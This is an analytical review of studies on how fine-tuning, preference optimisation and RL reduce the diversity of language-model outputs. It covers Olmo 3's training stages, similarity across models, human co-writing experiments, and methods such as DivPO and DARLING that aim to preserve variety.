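The developers of Olmo 3 published their training data and a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from each stage of three training sequences. All three sequences trace back to the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

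- Think is a reasoning model. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed, then a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.
- Instruct answers directly, without written reasoning. It starts from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and trains on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. It then goes through DPO on about 260,000 pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model, and the same kind of RL as Think.
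- RL-Zero skips fine-tuning and DPO and applies RL directly to the base model. It has six versions, which differ in their rewards and length of training.

These sequences and the base model make up 13 checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt from each checkpoint on 15 tasks, most of which had about 500 prompts. The tasks covered summaries, code, maths, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested topics. For the Think models, the researchers removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers.

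The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's distance.

| Training sequence | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Base diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average distance between two outputs fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. Almost all of Think's drop happened by the end of fine-tuning, while Instruct lost a further 23 points in DPO.

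RL had little effect on average output diversity, although there are theoretical reasons to expect narrowing when there is no KL penalty. Diversity did narrow in places, including on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. There, RL lowered the Instruct model's diversity by 37 points, probably because the reward favoured the dominant way of solving each problem.

The 93% figure for RL-Zero overstates how well RL preserves diversity, because training hardly changed these models. They solved 50 to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The type of reward also seemed to matter. The version trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's diversity and one trained on coding rewards kept 88%, although each figure comes from a single run.

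### Why the training data matters

The −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model, but Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on different data, raised this to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore removed 62 points in the first round and restored 24 in the second.

This makes sense because fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. If two related models write all the examples, the student learns their narrow range of answers. Examples from more sources cover a wider range, which leaves DPO more diversity to remove. In Think, the preferred and rejected answers were probably both close to what the model already wrote, so DPO could do little further narrowing.

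Some of the diversity lost in fine-tuning may come indirectly from rewards. DeepSeek-R1 went through large-scale RL before it wrote fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3, so any variety R1 lost during that training would be missing from the examples. That loss would appear in the stage-by-stage figures as a loss from imitation.

The averages also conceal large differences between tasks. This table gives the changes for fine-tuning, DPO and RL, in that order.

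| Task | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56, −6, −1 | −49, −9, −4 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75, −3, +1 | −65, −11, −1 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70, −8, +11 | −20, −53, −1 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60, −8, +6 | −9, −63, −3 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | −64, −6, 0 | −39, +21, −37 |

Karouzos and colleagues describe Think's diversity as collapsing at fine-tuning and Instruct's at DPO. That description fits the results for news summaries and program outputs, but not for stories or contested topics, where most of the loss in both models occurs at fine-tuning. The broader data also helped less on those tasks. It raised the share of base diversity retained from 44% to 51% for stories, but from 30% to 80% for news summaries.

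The study can't establish that the number of sources made the difference. The Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added examples of calling outside tools, and the diversity of the model trained on it had already collapsed. Nobody retrained Think with ten teachers instead of two. Karouzos and colleagues say only that diversity varies with the data, though they also advise developers against using just one or two teachers. Even if the advice is right, Instruct's final 34% suggests that broader fine-tuning data may only postpone the loss of diversity until DPO.

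### Turning off the reasoning

Think and Instruct differ in both their data and how they answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out the reasoning makes answers more alike by having the Think models skip it, starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. Diversity hardly changed on most tasks, while accuracy dropped by up to 32 points. They concluded that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that switching to direct answers does not recover diversity on any task.

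The figures for summaries don't fit the second part of that conclusion. Without reasoning, the distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 on news articles. The summaries also got worse. A judge preferred the Reddit summaries to reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%, so much of the recovered variety may be mistakes.

The study also covers only models with 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and tried a temperature of 1 only on the base model, where the average distance was 11% lower at 0.6 than at 1. That difference is small compared with the drops during training, but tuned models might respond to temperature differently.

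The RL stages also used verifiable rewards, so the results can't isolate a rubric reward's effect on output diversity. Instruct's DPO data comes closest to including a grader's judgement, since it mixes pairs judged by a GPT model with pairs from other sources.

### Better stories, but fewer kinds

On creative writing prompts, the Vendi score for 16 stories fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in both Think and Instruct. This means 16 stories from either finished model were about as varied as two or three completely unrelated stories. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared single stories in both orders, it preferred each finished model's story to the base model's 97.3% of the time.

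| Model | Vendi score out of 16 | Win rate against base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | – |
| Instruct after fine-tuning | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct after DPO | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Think after fine-tuning | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero with maths rewards | 7.0 | 49.9% |

Most of the gain in quality and most of the loss in variety happened by the end of fine-tuning. DPO and RL then raised quality and reduced variety a little more. RL-Zero preserved all the variety, but its writing was no better than the base model's, as one would expect from rewards that had nothing to do with fiction.

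The win rate is a weak test, because a base model isn't trained to answer requests and its output may depart from the prompt or not be a story. Such failures also raise its Vendi score, since broken text differs greatly in meaning from a good story. Some of the drop from 6.9 to 2.6 is therefore probably no loss to readers. It is hard to estimate how much, because no program can pick out the acceptable stories and measure only those.

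### Separating errors from lost variety

Programs can pick out the correct answers on six of the 15 tasks, which is how Karouzos and colleagues separated real narrowing from the removal of errors. The share of the loss that removing errors can't explain is

share = (drop in distance among correct outputs) / (drop in distance among all outputs)

On IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, the distance among all outputs fell from 0.349 in the base model to 0.154 in the Instruct model, a drop of 0.195. Among correct outputs it fell from 0.333 to 0.155, a drop of 0.178, which is 91% of the drop among all outputs (0.178/0.195). The next table gives this share for all six tasks, alongside the shares in the paper's text.

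| Task | All outputs, base to Instruct | Correct outputs, base to Instruct | Share from these figures | Share stated in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
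| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

Averaging over different checkpoints may explain the small mismatches, but the one for MBPP is too large for that. In Think's figures, real narrowing accounts for 65% of the MBPP loss, and no fine-tuned or DPO checkpoint comes close to the 38% given in the text. The shares due to errors and real narrowing may have been swapped in the text, which would make the correct figure for real narrowing 62%. If so, most of the loss on MBPP was real narrowing, and HumanEval is the only one of the six tasks where errors explain most of the loss.

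The calculation is also least reliable on HumanEval. The base model solved only 14% of those problems in sixteen attempts, and measuring distance among correct outputs requires at least two per problem. The base model's figure therefore covers mainly the problems that were easiest for it, while Instruct's covers nearly all the HumanEval problems.

Narrowing among correct answers makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raises a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%. Think gains only 0.4 points, mostly because it is already right 93% of the time, but also because its sixteen answers are nearly identical. On HumanEval, Think beats Instruct on the first attempt, 87.7% to 81.2%, but Instruct solves more problems within sixteen attempts, 98.2% to 95.7%. Voting can even lower accuracy when the most common answer is wrong, as it did for every model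 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

### Counting only good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that high-quality outputs from preference-tuned models can be more diverse than those from untuned models. This appears to conflict with the Olmo 3 figures, in which correct outputs from the final Instruct model were less varied than the base model's on all six tasks.

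Both results can hold, depending on how the measure treats bad outputs. Karouzos and colleagues discarded them and measured how different the remaining answers were from each other. Another approach is to keep bad outputs in the count, give them no credit, and measure how much variety there is among the good answers a model produces in a fixed number of attempts. A model can gain on that kind of measure simply by writing more good answers.

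Instruct is less varied than the base model, but its higher accuracy on IFEval can reverse the ranking if pairs with an incorrect output count as zero distance. The base model followed the instructions in 45% of its outputs and Instruct in 82%. If all prompts were equally hard, two random outputs would both be correct 20% of the time for the base model and 67% of the time for Instruct. The average distance would then be 0.20 × 0.333, or about 0.07, for the base model and 0.67 × 0.155, or about 0.10, for Instruct.

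Real prompts vary in difficulty, which raises the base model's figure more than Instruct's, so the true gap would be smaller and might disappear. The calculation still shows that two sensible measures can rank the same two models differently. The measure that counts good answers is more useful to a programmer who generates sixteen solutions and keeps those that pass the tests, while someone who reads many competent stories from one assistant will care more about how much they differ.

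### Similarity between companies' models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether each model narrows towards a different kind of answer, in which case users could get variety by switching models. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, collected 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models, and reported detailed results for 25 of those models.

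The average similarity between a single model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which come from different companies and countries, averaged 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two other models produced the same motto word for word, but this is weaker evidence because both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

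Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may have become alike because they share training data or were trained on other models' outputs. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on answers by DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI models. The study compared finished models, so it can't show at which stage they became alike.

To give the similarity figures a reference point, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that, whoever writes them. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they measured the similarity of pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by clustering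 the embeddings and by having a language model label each answer.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | 20–32% |
| Same request, all pairs, with sampling meant to add variety | – | 61% |

A similarity of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. But pairs of the models' answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so an effect remains under the stricter comparison. That baseline may even be too high, because all its answers came from models and may share a similar style.

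The objection applies less to the Olmo 3 study, which compares a tuned model with its own base model on the same prompts. Any similarity imposed by the prompt should affect both models, except where the base model drifts off topic. The absolute figures from the two studies can't be compared directly because the studies used different embedding models, temperatures and prompts.

### Metaphors for time

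The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the answers appear as a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues quote an earlier wording, in which the answers "form just two primary clusters". The current caption describes two prominent regions in the plot, while the main text still refers to "two primary visual clusters".

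Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from the original models, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. The rest used many rarer images, and a good number of these answers came from one model that replied with lists. This contradicts the description of two clusters, but the answers still varied little. Time was also an unusually favourable example for finding sameness, because it gave the least variety within a model of the twelve topics that the researchers tried with 15 newer models.

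A model that constantly uses the river as a metaphor for time might be reproducing human habits, since the metaphor is one of the oldest for time. Nobody knows how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Skobelev and colleagues had human data for other tasks. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question match and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. On three large social surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers measured structural similarity instead of exact matches, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's solutions were more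 varied than the human programmers' solutions. The human reference contained only accepted solutions, so some of that model's extra variety may have come from faulty code.

### How judges score answers that people like equally

Jiang and colleagues also tested how closely the reward models and LLM judges that supply rewards match human ratings. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. Both kinds of grader tracked the average human rating less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

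This matters for training because, if a reward model scores one of two equally liked answers higher, optimisation magnifies the gap.

The weaker correlations are only modest evidence that graders do this. Removing the clearly good and clearly bad cases tends to lower correlations, even if the grader is equally accurate on the rest. Average human ratings are also noisier where people disagree. A more direct test would take answers with nearly identical average human ratings and measure how far apart a reward model scores them, relative to the usual spread of its scores.

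### Contested topics and variety on request

On PRISM, which tests contested topics, Think and Instruct ended with almost the same embedding distance, 0.09, compared with 0.41 for the base model. But Think scored 1.04 on NLI diversity and Instruct scored 0.95. A score above 1 means that answers contradict one another more than they agree. Think's answers may still have taken different sides in similar language, or they may have been inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell which.

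All these measurements use model outputs from prompts that don't request a point of view. Dierking and colleagues distinguish this default behaviour from steerability, the ability to express a given view on request. A model could recommend the same meat dish to everyone by default but switch when a user mentions being vegan. It would score badly on every diversity measure even though the user would lose nothing.

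The one-sided training experiments covered six cultural values, with a separate copy of the model trained towards each side of each value. This made twelve runs per model and method. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the right answer when told to follow each side in turn.

The models could follow either side at first, but their steerability declined as training continued under supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RL. In DPO and RL, weakening the KL penalty (lowering β) reduced steerability further for the same number of training steps. With a small β, a model can therefore lose both the ability and the tendency to express a view.

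The decline came later in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the requested option could still write an argument for it, so a multiple-choice test may overstate the early decline.

These runs had only one training goal, while released models are trained on many at once, so the runs don't establish that Olmo 3 or any commercial model has lost views in this way. They do show that the 78% loss of diversity in Think's answers on PRISM could mean either that the model can still give the missing answers when asked or that it no longer can. Researchers could find out which by running the steering test on the published Olmo 3 checkpoints, allowing for the base model's weaker ability to follow instructions.

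## Studies with human writers and readers

Measurements of released models use unedited text. People who write with a model can reject or rewrite its suggestions, which might restore some of the variety that training removed. To find out, researchers have compared texts that people wrote with and without AI. Others have asked readers which texts they prefer, and compared the preferences of trained writers with those of general readers.

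### Essays written with a base model and a tuned model

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, separated the effect of using a model from the effect of tuning it. They hired 38 experienced writers to write essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with a version of InstructGPT. Writers pressed the Tab key to see five possible continuations. They had to do this at least five times per essay but could reject every suggestion.

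The study collected 100 essays in each condition. To compare their content, the researchers had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points between essays (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Share of five-word phrases that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

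Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The extra similarity came from the text InstructGPT wrote, as the key points that writers supplied themselves were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. InstructGPT's five suggestions at any point also overlapped more than GPT-3's did (0.20 against 0.11). Writers relied on the two models about equally, accepting suggestions around 70% of the time and letting the model write about a third of the text, so the presence of suggestions alone doesn't explain the difference.

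This is good evidence that the tuned model narrowed the essays, but it doesn't isolate the effect of learning from preferences. InstructGPT models also went through supervised fine-tuning, the stage where Olmo 3 lost most of its variety on stories and contested topics. The version in the experiment, text-davinci-003, belonged to OpenAI's later GPT-3.5 series, so the two models probably differed in their original training as well.

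Similarity rose by only about 8%. Each essay's similarity score depends on the other essays on its topic, so the scores aren't independent. The ordinary t-test that Padmakumar and He used therefore makes the result look more certain than it is. The fall in distinct key points is more reliable, because they tested it by repeatedly shuffling whole essays between conditions.

The tuned model didn't noticeably improve the essays either. Ratings of ten essays from each condition showed no clear difference in quality, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest benefit.

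### Story ideas from GPT-4

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) is the best-known evidence that AI can help individual writers while making their work more alike. In the study, 293 people wrote eight-sentence adventure stories for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote without AI, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and writers couldn't copy and paste it. Another 600 people rated the stories on nine-point scales before learning which writers had used AI.

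Access to five ideas raised stories' novelty ratings by 8.1% and their usefulness ratings by 9.0%, or about 0.3 and 0.5 points on the nine-point scale. Usefulness included how publishable a story seemed. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. The ideas mainly helped writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test, bringing them up to the level of the high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

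The stories also became more similar, by 0.9 points out of 100 with one idea and 0.7 with five. These increases are modest but not trivial, because scores among people writing alone spanned only 8.1 points.

In the essay experiment, the similarity between essays came from text the model had written. In this study, the writers typed every word themselves, but their stories were still about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas than stories by people who wrote alone. A model can therefore make a group's writing less diverse through its ideas, even if nobody uses its sentences.

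Doshi and Hauser had no base-model condition, so their result can't show whether tuning caused the loss of variety. They also sent GPT-4 the same prompt for every request on a topic. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends the experiment, using ten different personas to generate 300 story plots. It suggests that the loss of variety may come partly from giving everyone the same set-up and not from an inherent limit of the technology.

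### Paying writers for quality or for originality

Both early experiments restricted how people could use the model, and neither rewarded originality. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, removed the restriction and varied the reward. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 wrote product pitches for a camera. Half of each group could talk freely with GPT-5 Mini while writing. Within each half, some writers could earn a bonus for quality, which the researchers graded on a rubric, and others could earn one only if their entries were among the most original.

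The model's first full drafts were very alike, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up". On average, they were 43% more similar to each other than people's final versions were, by embedding-based measures. But on 19 of 28 such tests, texts written with AI remained significantly more alike than texts written alone. In the story trial, the difference in wording between the two groups had almost disappeared by the end, but embedding measures still showed more similarity among the stories written with AI, perhaps in narrative and style. The writers had planned their stories before they could use the model, so the remaining similarity doesn't come from asking it for a premise.

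In the pitch trial, paying writers for originality made AI-assisted texts more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The effect was not significant in the smaller story trial. Writers paid for originality still used the model but copied less of its text. In the pitch trial, a median of 67% of their text matched the model's wording, compared with 87% for writers paid for quality. The texts by writers paid for originality scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

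The quality bonus resembles a rubric reward in training because two writers who submitted almost the same good pitch could both earn it. Similarity to other pitches reduced a writer's chance of earning the originality bonus. However, only a limited number of writers could win the originality bonus, while any number could win the quality bonus, so competition itself may explain some of the difference.

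### Where a person enters the process

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, studied writing in which AI does most of the work. Each story took six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories a different person did each step, and for others GPT-4 Turbo did them all. General readers rated the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. But the all-AI stories were more alike, with an average distance of 0.19 between stories on the same prompt, compared with 0.53 for the all-human stories.

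Some of the variety among the human stories came from drafts that didn't follow the prompt closely. For a prompt about a conscious AI, one draft described a young man asleep on a bench. The next person turned the scene into an AI's first experience of having a body, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Revision reduced diversity by 0.11 across the human chains, but most of the gap with the AI stories remained. Two all-AI chains independently produced a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

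In further chains, a person took over one role and AI did the rest. Human planners increased diversity without lowering creativity ratings, and the added variety remained after the AI drafted and revised the stories. Human revisers also increased diversity, but their stories received lower ratings. As in the results with GPT-4's ideas, whoever supplies the premise strongly influences how varied the stories are.

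Not every experiment has found that AI reduces variety. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, AI agents or both developed stories over repeated rounds. The AI-only networks started with the most diverse stories but lost some diversity, while the mixed networks started with less, gained steadily and finished with the most. The outcome therefore depends on how people and models work together. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier studies for covering only a few fixed combinations of agents, tasks and users.

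### Trained writers and general readers

General readers supplied the ratings in both story experiments that found higher creativity with AI. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested whether experts agree with general readers. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. The writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and the general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

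In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| AI passage and question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted models, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
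| Fine-tuned model, better written | 58% | 70% |

The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look more extreme than ordinary odds would. For the MFA readers' judgements of quality, the ratio is 0.13, which is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. In a choice between two passages, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so the readers preferred the human passage by a little under 3 to 1, not 8 to 1. The same conversion gives the other percentages for prompted models and reproduces the paper's own percentages for the fine-tuned one.

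The two groups disagreed about which prompted passages were better written. The experts also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. On writing quality, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08, barely above chance, among general readers.

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference for human writing and strengthened the general readers' preference for AI writing. It also made the AI text much harder to detect, with a detector flagging 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to reject the passages that the detector scored as most machine-like, while general readers did not. Measured features of style, mainly clichés, explained only about 16% of that tendency, so the experts were probably also responding to other things.

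The fine-tuned model learned by imitating published books, without any preference data or rubric. In medicine, by contrast, Gunjal and colleagues got their weakest results from imitation. A novelist's complete works provide far more text in one consistent voice than a collection of expert answers, and the task here was to reproduce that voice. The MFA writers also had to work in someone else's style, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the model's writing to these writers' own fiction, or to a whole novel.

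### Whose preferences should the reward follow?

Suppose a developer trained one reward model on the general readers' judgements of quality and another on the experts'. Suppose also that the reference model writes in the style of a prompted AI model and in the style of an MFA writer equally often. At a β of 0.1, the best policy under the general readers' reward would produce the AI style 95% of the time, while the best policy under the experts' reward would produce the MFA style about 27,000 times as often as the AI style.

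Combining the two groups' preferences means choosing how much each group's taste counts. If each of the 544 readers had one vote, the AI style would win with 56%, because so few of them were experts. If a developer gave the groups equal weight, the human style would win.

The argument for training on general readers' preferences is that most books and chatbot answers are written for them. Chakrabarty and colleagues also attribute these readers' low agreement to diverse tastes, and training shouldn't treat differences in taste as errors. The argument for using experts' preferences is that experts apply a more consistent standard and notice faults that other people miss, although MFA programmes also teach particular tastes.

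The choice of judges mattered most for the prompted models. After the model was trained on whole books, both groups of judges preferred it, although by different margins. Improving the text may therefore reduce disagreement between the groups, at least in imitation tasks.

### Shared habits of plot

*Echoes in AI* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 continued the opening of a Kafka story, its continuations were conventional and much alike, whereas Kafka's own ending was unusual. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits on a larger scale. They took 10,272 published stories from anthologies, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, which produced 51,336 stories. An IBM Think article gives the number of published works as more than 100,000, but the paper gives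 10,272.

Language models compared a sample of the stories and proposed 304 features, such as how often the plot jumps in time. Another model then labeled every story for each feature. In a check of 240 labels, this model agreed well with people (kappa 0.84).

| Narrative choice | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choices bring about the ending | 69% | 46% |
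| Emotion shown through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |

A classifier using only the 257 features unrelated to style separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. Editing clichés and overwritten sentences out of 278 Gemini stories lowered the score only from 95.5 to 93.9. Rewarding a model for better sentences could therefore leave these plot habits unchanged.

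The researchers looked for features that distinguish the sources, so high accuracy doesn't by itself mean that AI stories are all alike. The distances between stories are better evidence. The average AI model was closer to the other models than to the human authors, and human stories were about a fifth more spread out around their average than AI stories were around theirs. Of the six stories for each prompt, the human one was the rarest 58% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. The 58% figure probably overstates the difference, because five-sixths of the collection is AI writing, which gives a typical AI story many more potential near neighbours.

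Each model wrote one story per prompt, so these results concern variety across prompts. They also compare single models with a large group of authors, and one person who wrote 10,000 stories would probably also repeat some habits. The comparison still matters because millions of people share a few models. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) examines two other possible problems: whether the prompts determine some of the features, and how well the automatic labels match a person's reading.

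Russell and colleagues tested only finished models, so their study can't show which stage of training produced these habits. One habit resembles what a writing rubric might encourage. AI stories named an emotion directly only 8% of the time, compared with 29% for human stories, and usually described a tight chest or cold sweat instead. "Show, don't tell" was one of the 13 criteria that Motwani and colleagues used for fiction, and a policy that followed that rule too literally would write this way. But a model could equally have picked up the habit by imitating another model's stories.

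### Individual gain and collective sameness

Doshi and Hauser compare the conflict between individual benefit and collective variety to a social dilemma. A writer who gets better ratings with AI has a reason to keep using it, whatever other writers do. If all writers use it, their stories become more alike, and no single writer can prevent this by giving it up. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites further evidence of this loss of variety from three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to the whole set as each GPT-4 essay.

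The dilemma is weaker when writers are rewarded for originality, as some of Jo and Raghavan's were. It is also weaker if the individual gain is smaller than it appears. The experiments that found higher ratings relied on general readers, and trained writers might not have seen the same improvement. AI may also help people finish stories they would otherwise never have written, which could increase variety even if the average story became more conventional.

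In these experiments, people judged stories one at a time or in pairs. A reader could prefer the AI-assisted story every time and still tire of such stories after a month.

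## Tests of methods meant to keep outputs diverse

Training can directly discourage repetition only if it compares answers to the same prompt with each other. Slocum and colleagues' method gives variety more weight without making that comparison, and Verbalized Sampling changes only the prompt. Several newer methods make the comparison when constructing training pairs, calculating the reward or weighting the data. Other researchers have asked how much variety a model should have and whose preferences it should reflect.

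### Rare answers as winners

When developers use DPO on a model's own answers, they usually take the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method, DivPO, that changes only how these two answers are chosen.

1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
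2. A setting called ρ defines a top group and a bottom group. At a ρ of 30%, the top group holds every answer whose score is within 30% of the full range from the highest score, and the bottom group holds those equally close to the lowest.
3. The most unusual answer in the top group becomes the preferred one, and the most common answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.
4. The model trains on this pair with the normal DPO loss.

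An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare in the pool, or if an LLM judge picks it as the most different.

Suppose a model writes six stories about a lighthouse keeper. The last column gives how often it writes a story of each kind.

| Story | Score | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A. An estranged father returns | 10 | 40% |
| B. A message arrives in a bottle | 9 | 25% |
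| C. The keeper rents the lamp room to an insomniac | 8 | 4% |
| D. A confusing story in reverse order | 5 | 1% |
| E. The storm was only a dream | 3 | 20% |
| F. An unfinished story | 0 | 10% |

Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer A to F, making the most common story even more common. With ρ at 30%, the top group is A, B and C, and the bottom group is E and F, so DivPO trains the model to prefer C to E. Story A isn't in the pair, so it becomes less common only if some of its probability shifts to C. With ρ at 50%, D enters the top group and replaces C as the preferred story because D is rarer, so the model learns to write a mediocre story.

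In their first test, Lanchantin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invent a person's first name, birthplace and job 10,000 times. They measured diversity as the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs. The original model named more than 10% of its people Astrid and averaged 24% on this measure. Online DPO, which generates new answers throughout training, lowered the average to 8.5%, while online DivPO raised it to 54.1%. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference between these two figures in percentage points. The reward model gave both methods' outputs almost the same score.

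In the second test, models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used "witness" 11 times in 16 lists, while no word appeared more than five times in DivPO's lists.

The paper's abstract calls the 74.6% an increase in story diversity, although it was measured on word lists. When the original Llama model turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, the stories from DivPO's lists had 15% more distinct words than the stories from DPO's lists and scored about 2% lower on quality. With ρ at 50%, the stories from DivPO's lists had 30% more distinct words and scored about 7% lower.

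A reward model produced all these quality scores, and it had also chosen the training pairs for the word lists. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) later had people pick the more diverse of two creative-writing responses, and its method won more often than the baselines, which included DivPO. Because people compared single responses, they judged variety within a text, not between texts.

### Multiplying quality by distinctness

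Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) include diversity in the reward in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Their method, DARLING, uses GRPO with groups of eight answers. It uses a classifier trained on human labels to detect whether two answers say essentially the same thing, then clusters the matching answers. An answer's distinctness is the share of the other answers that are in different clusters. In the paper's example of four jokes about programming, two rely on the double meaning of "bug" and score 2/3 each, while the other two each use a different idea and score 1.

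The reward is

reward = quality × distinctness

This formula rewards a good answer more than a poor one for being different. Suppose one of the bug jokes has a quality of 0.6 and a more original joke has 0.3. Adding the two parts favors the original joke, 1.30 to 1.27, despite its lower quality. Multiplying them favors the bug joke, 0.40 to 0.30. Adding also requires developers to choose a weight that balances the two scales.

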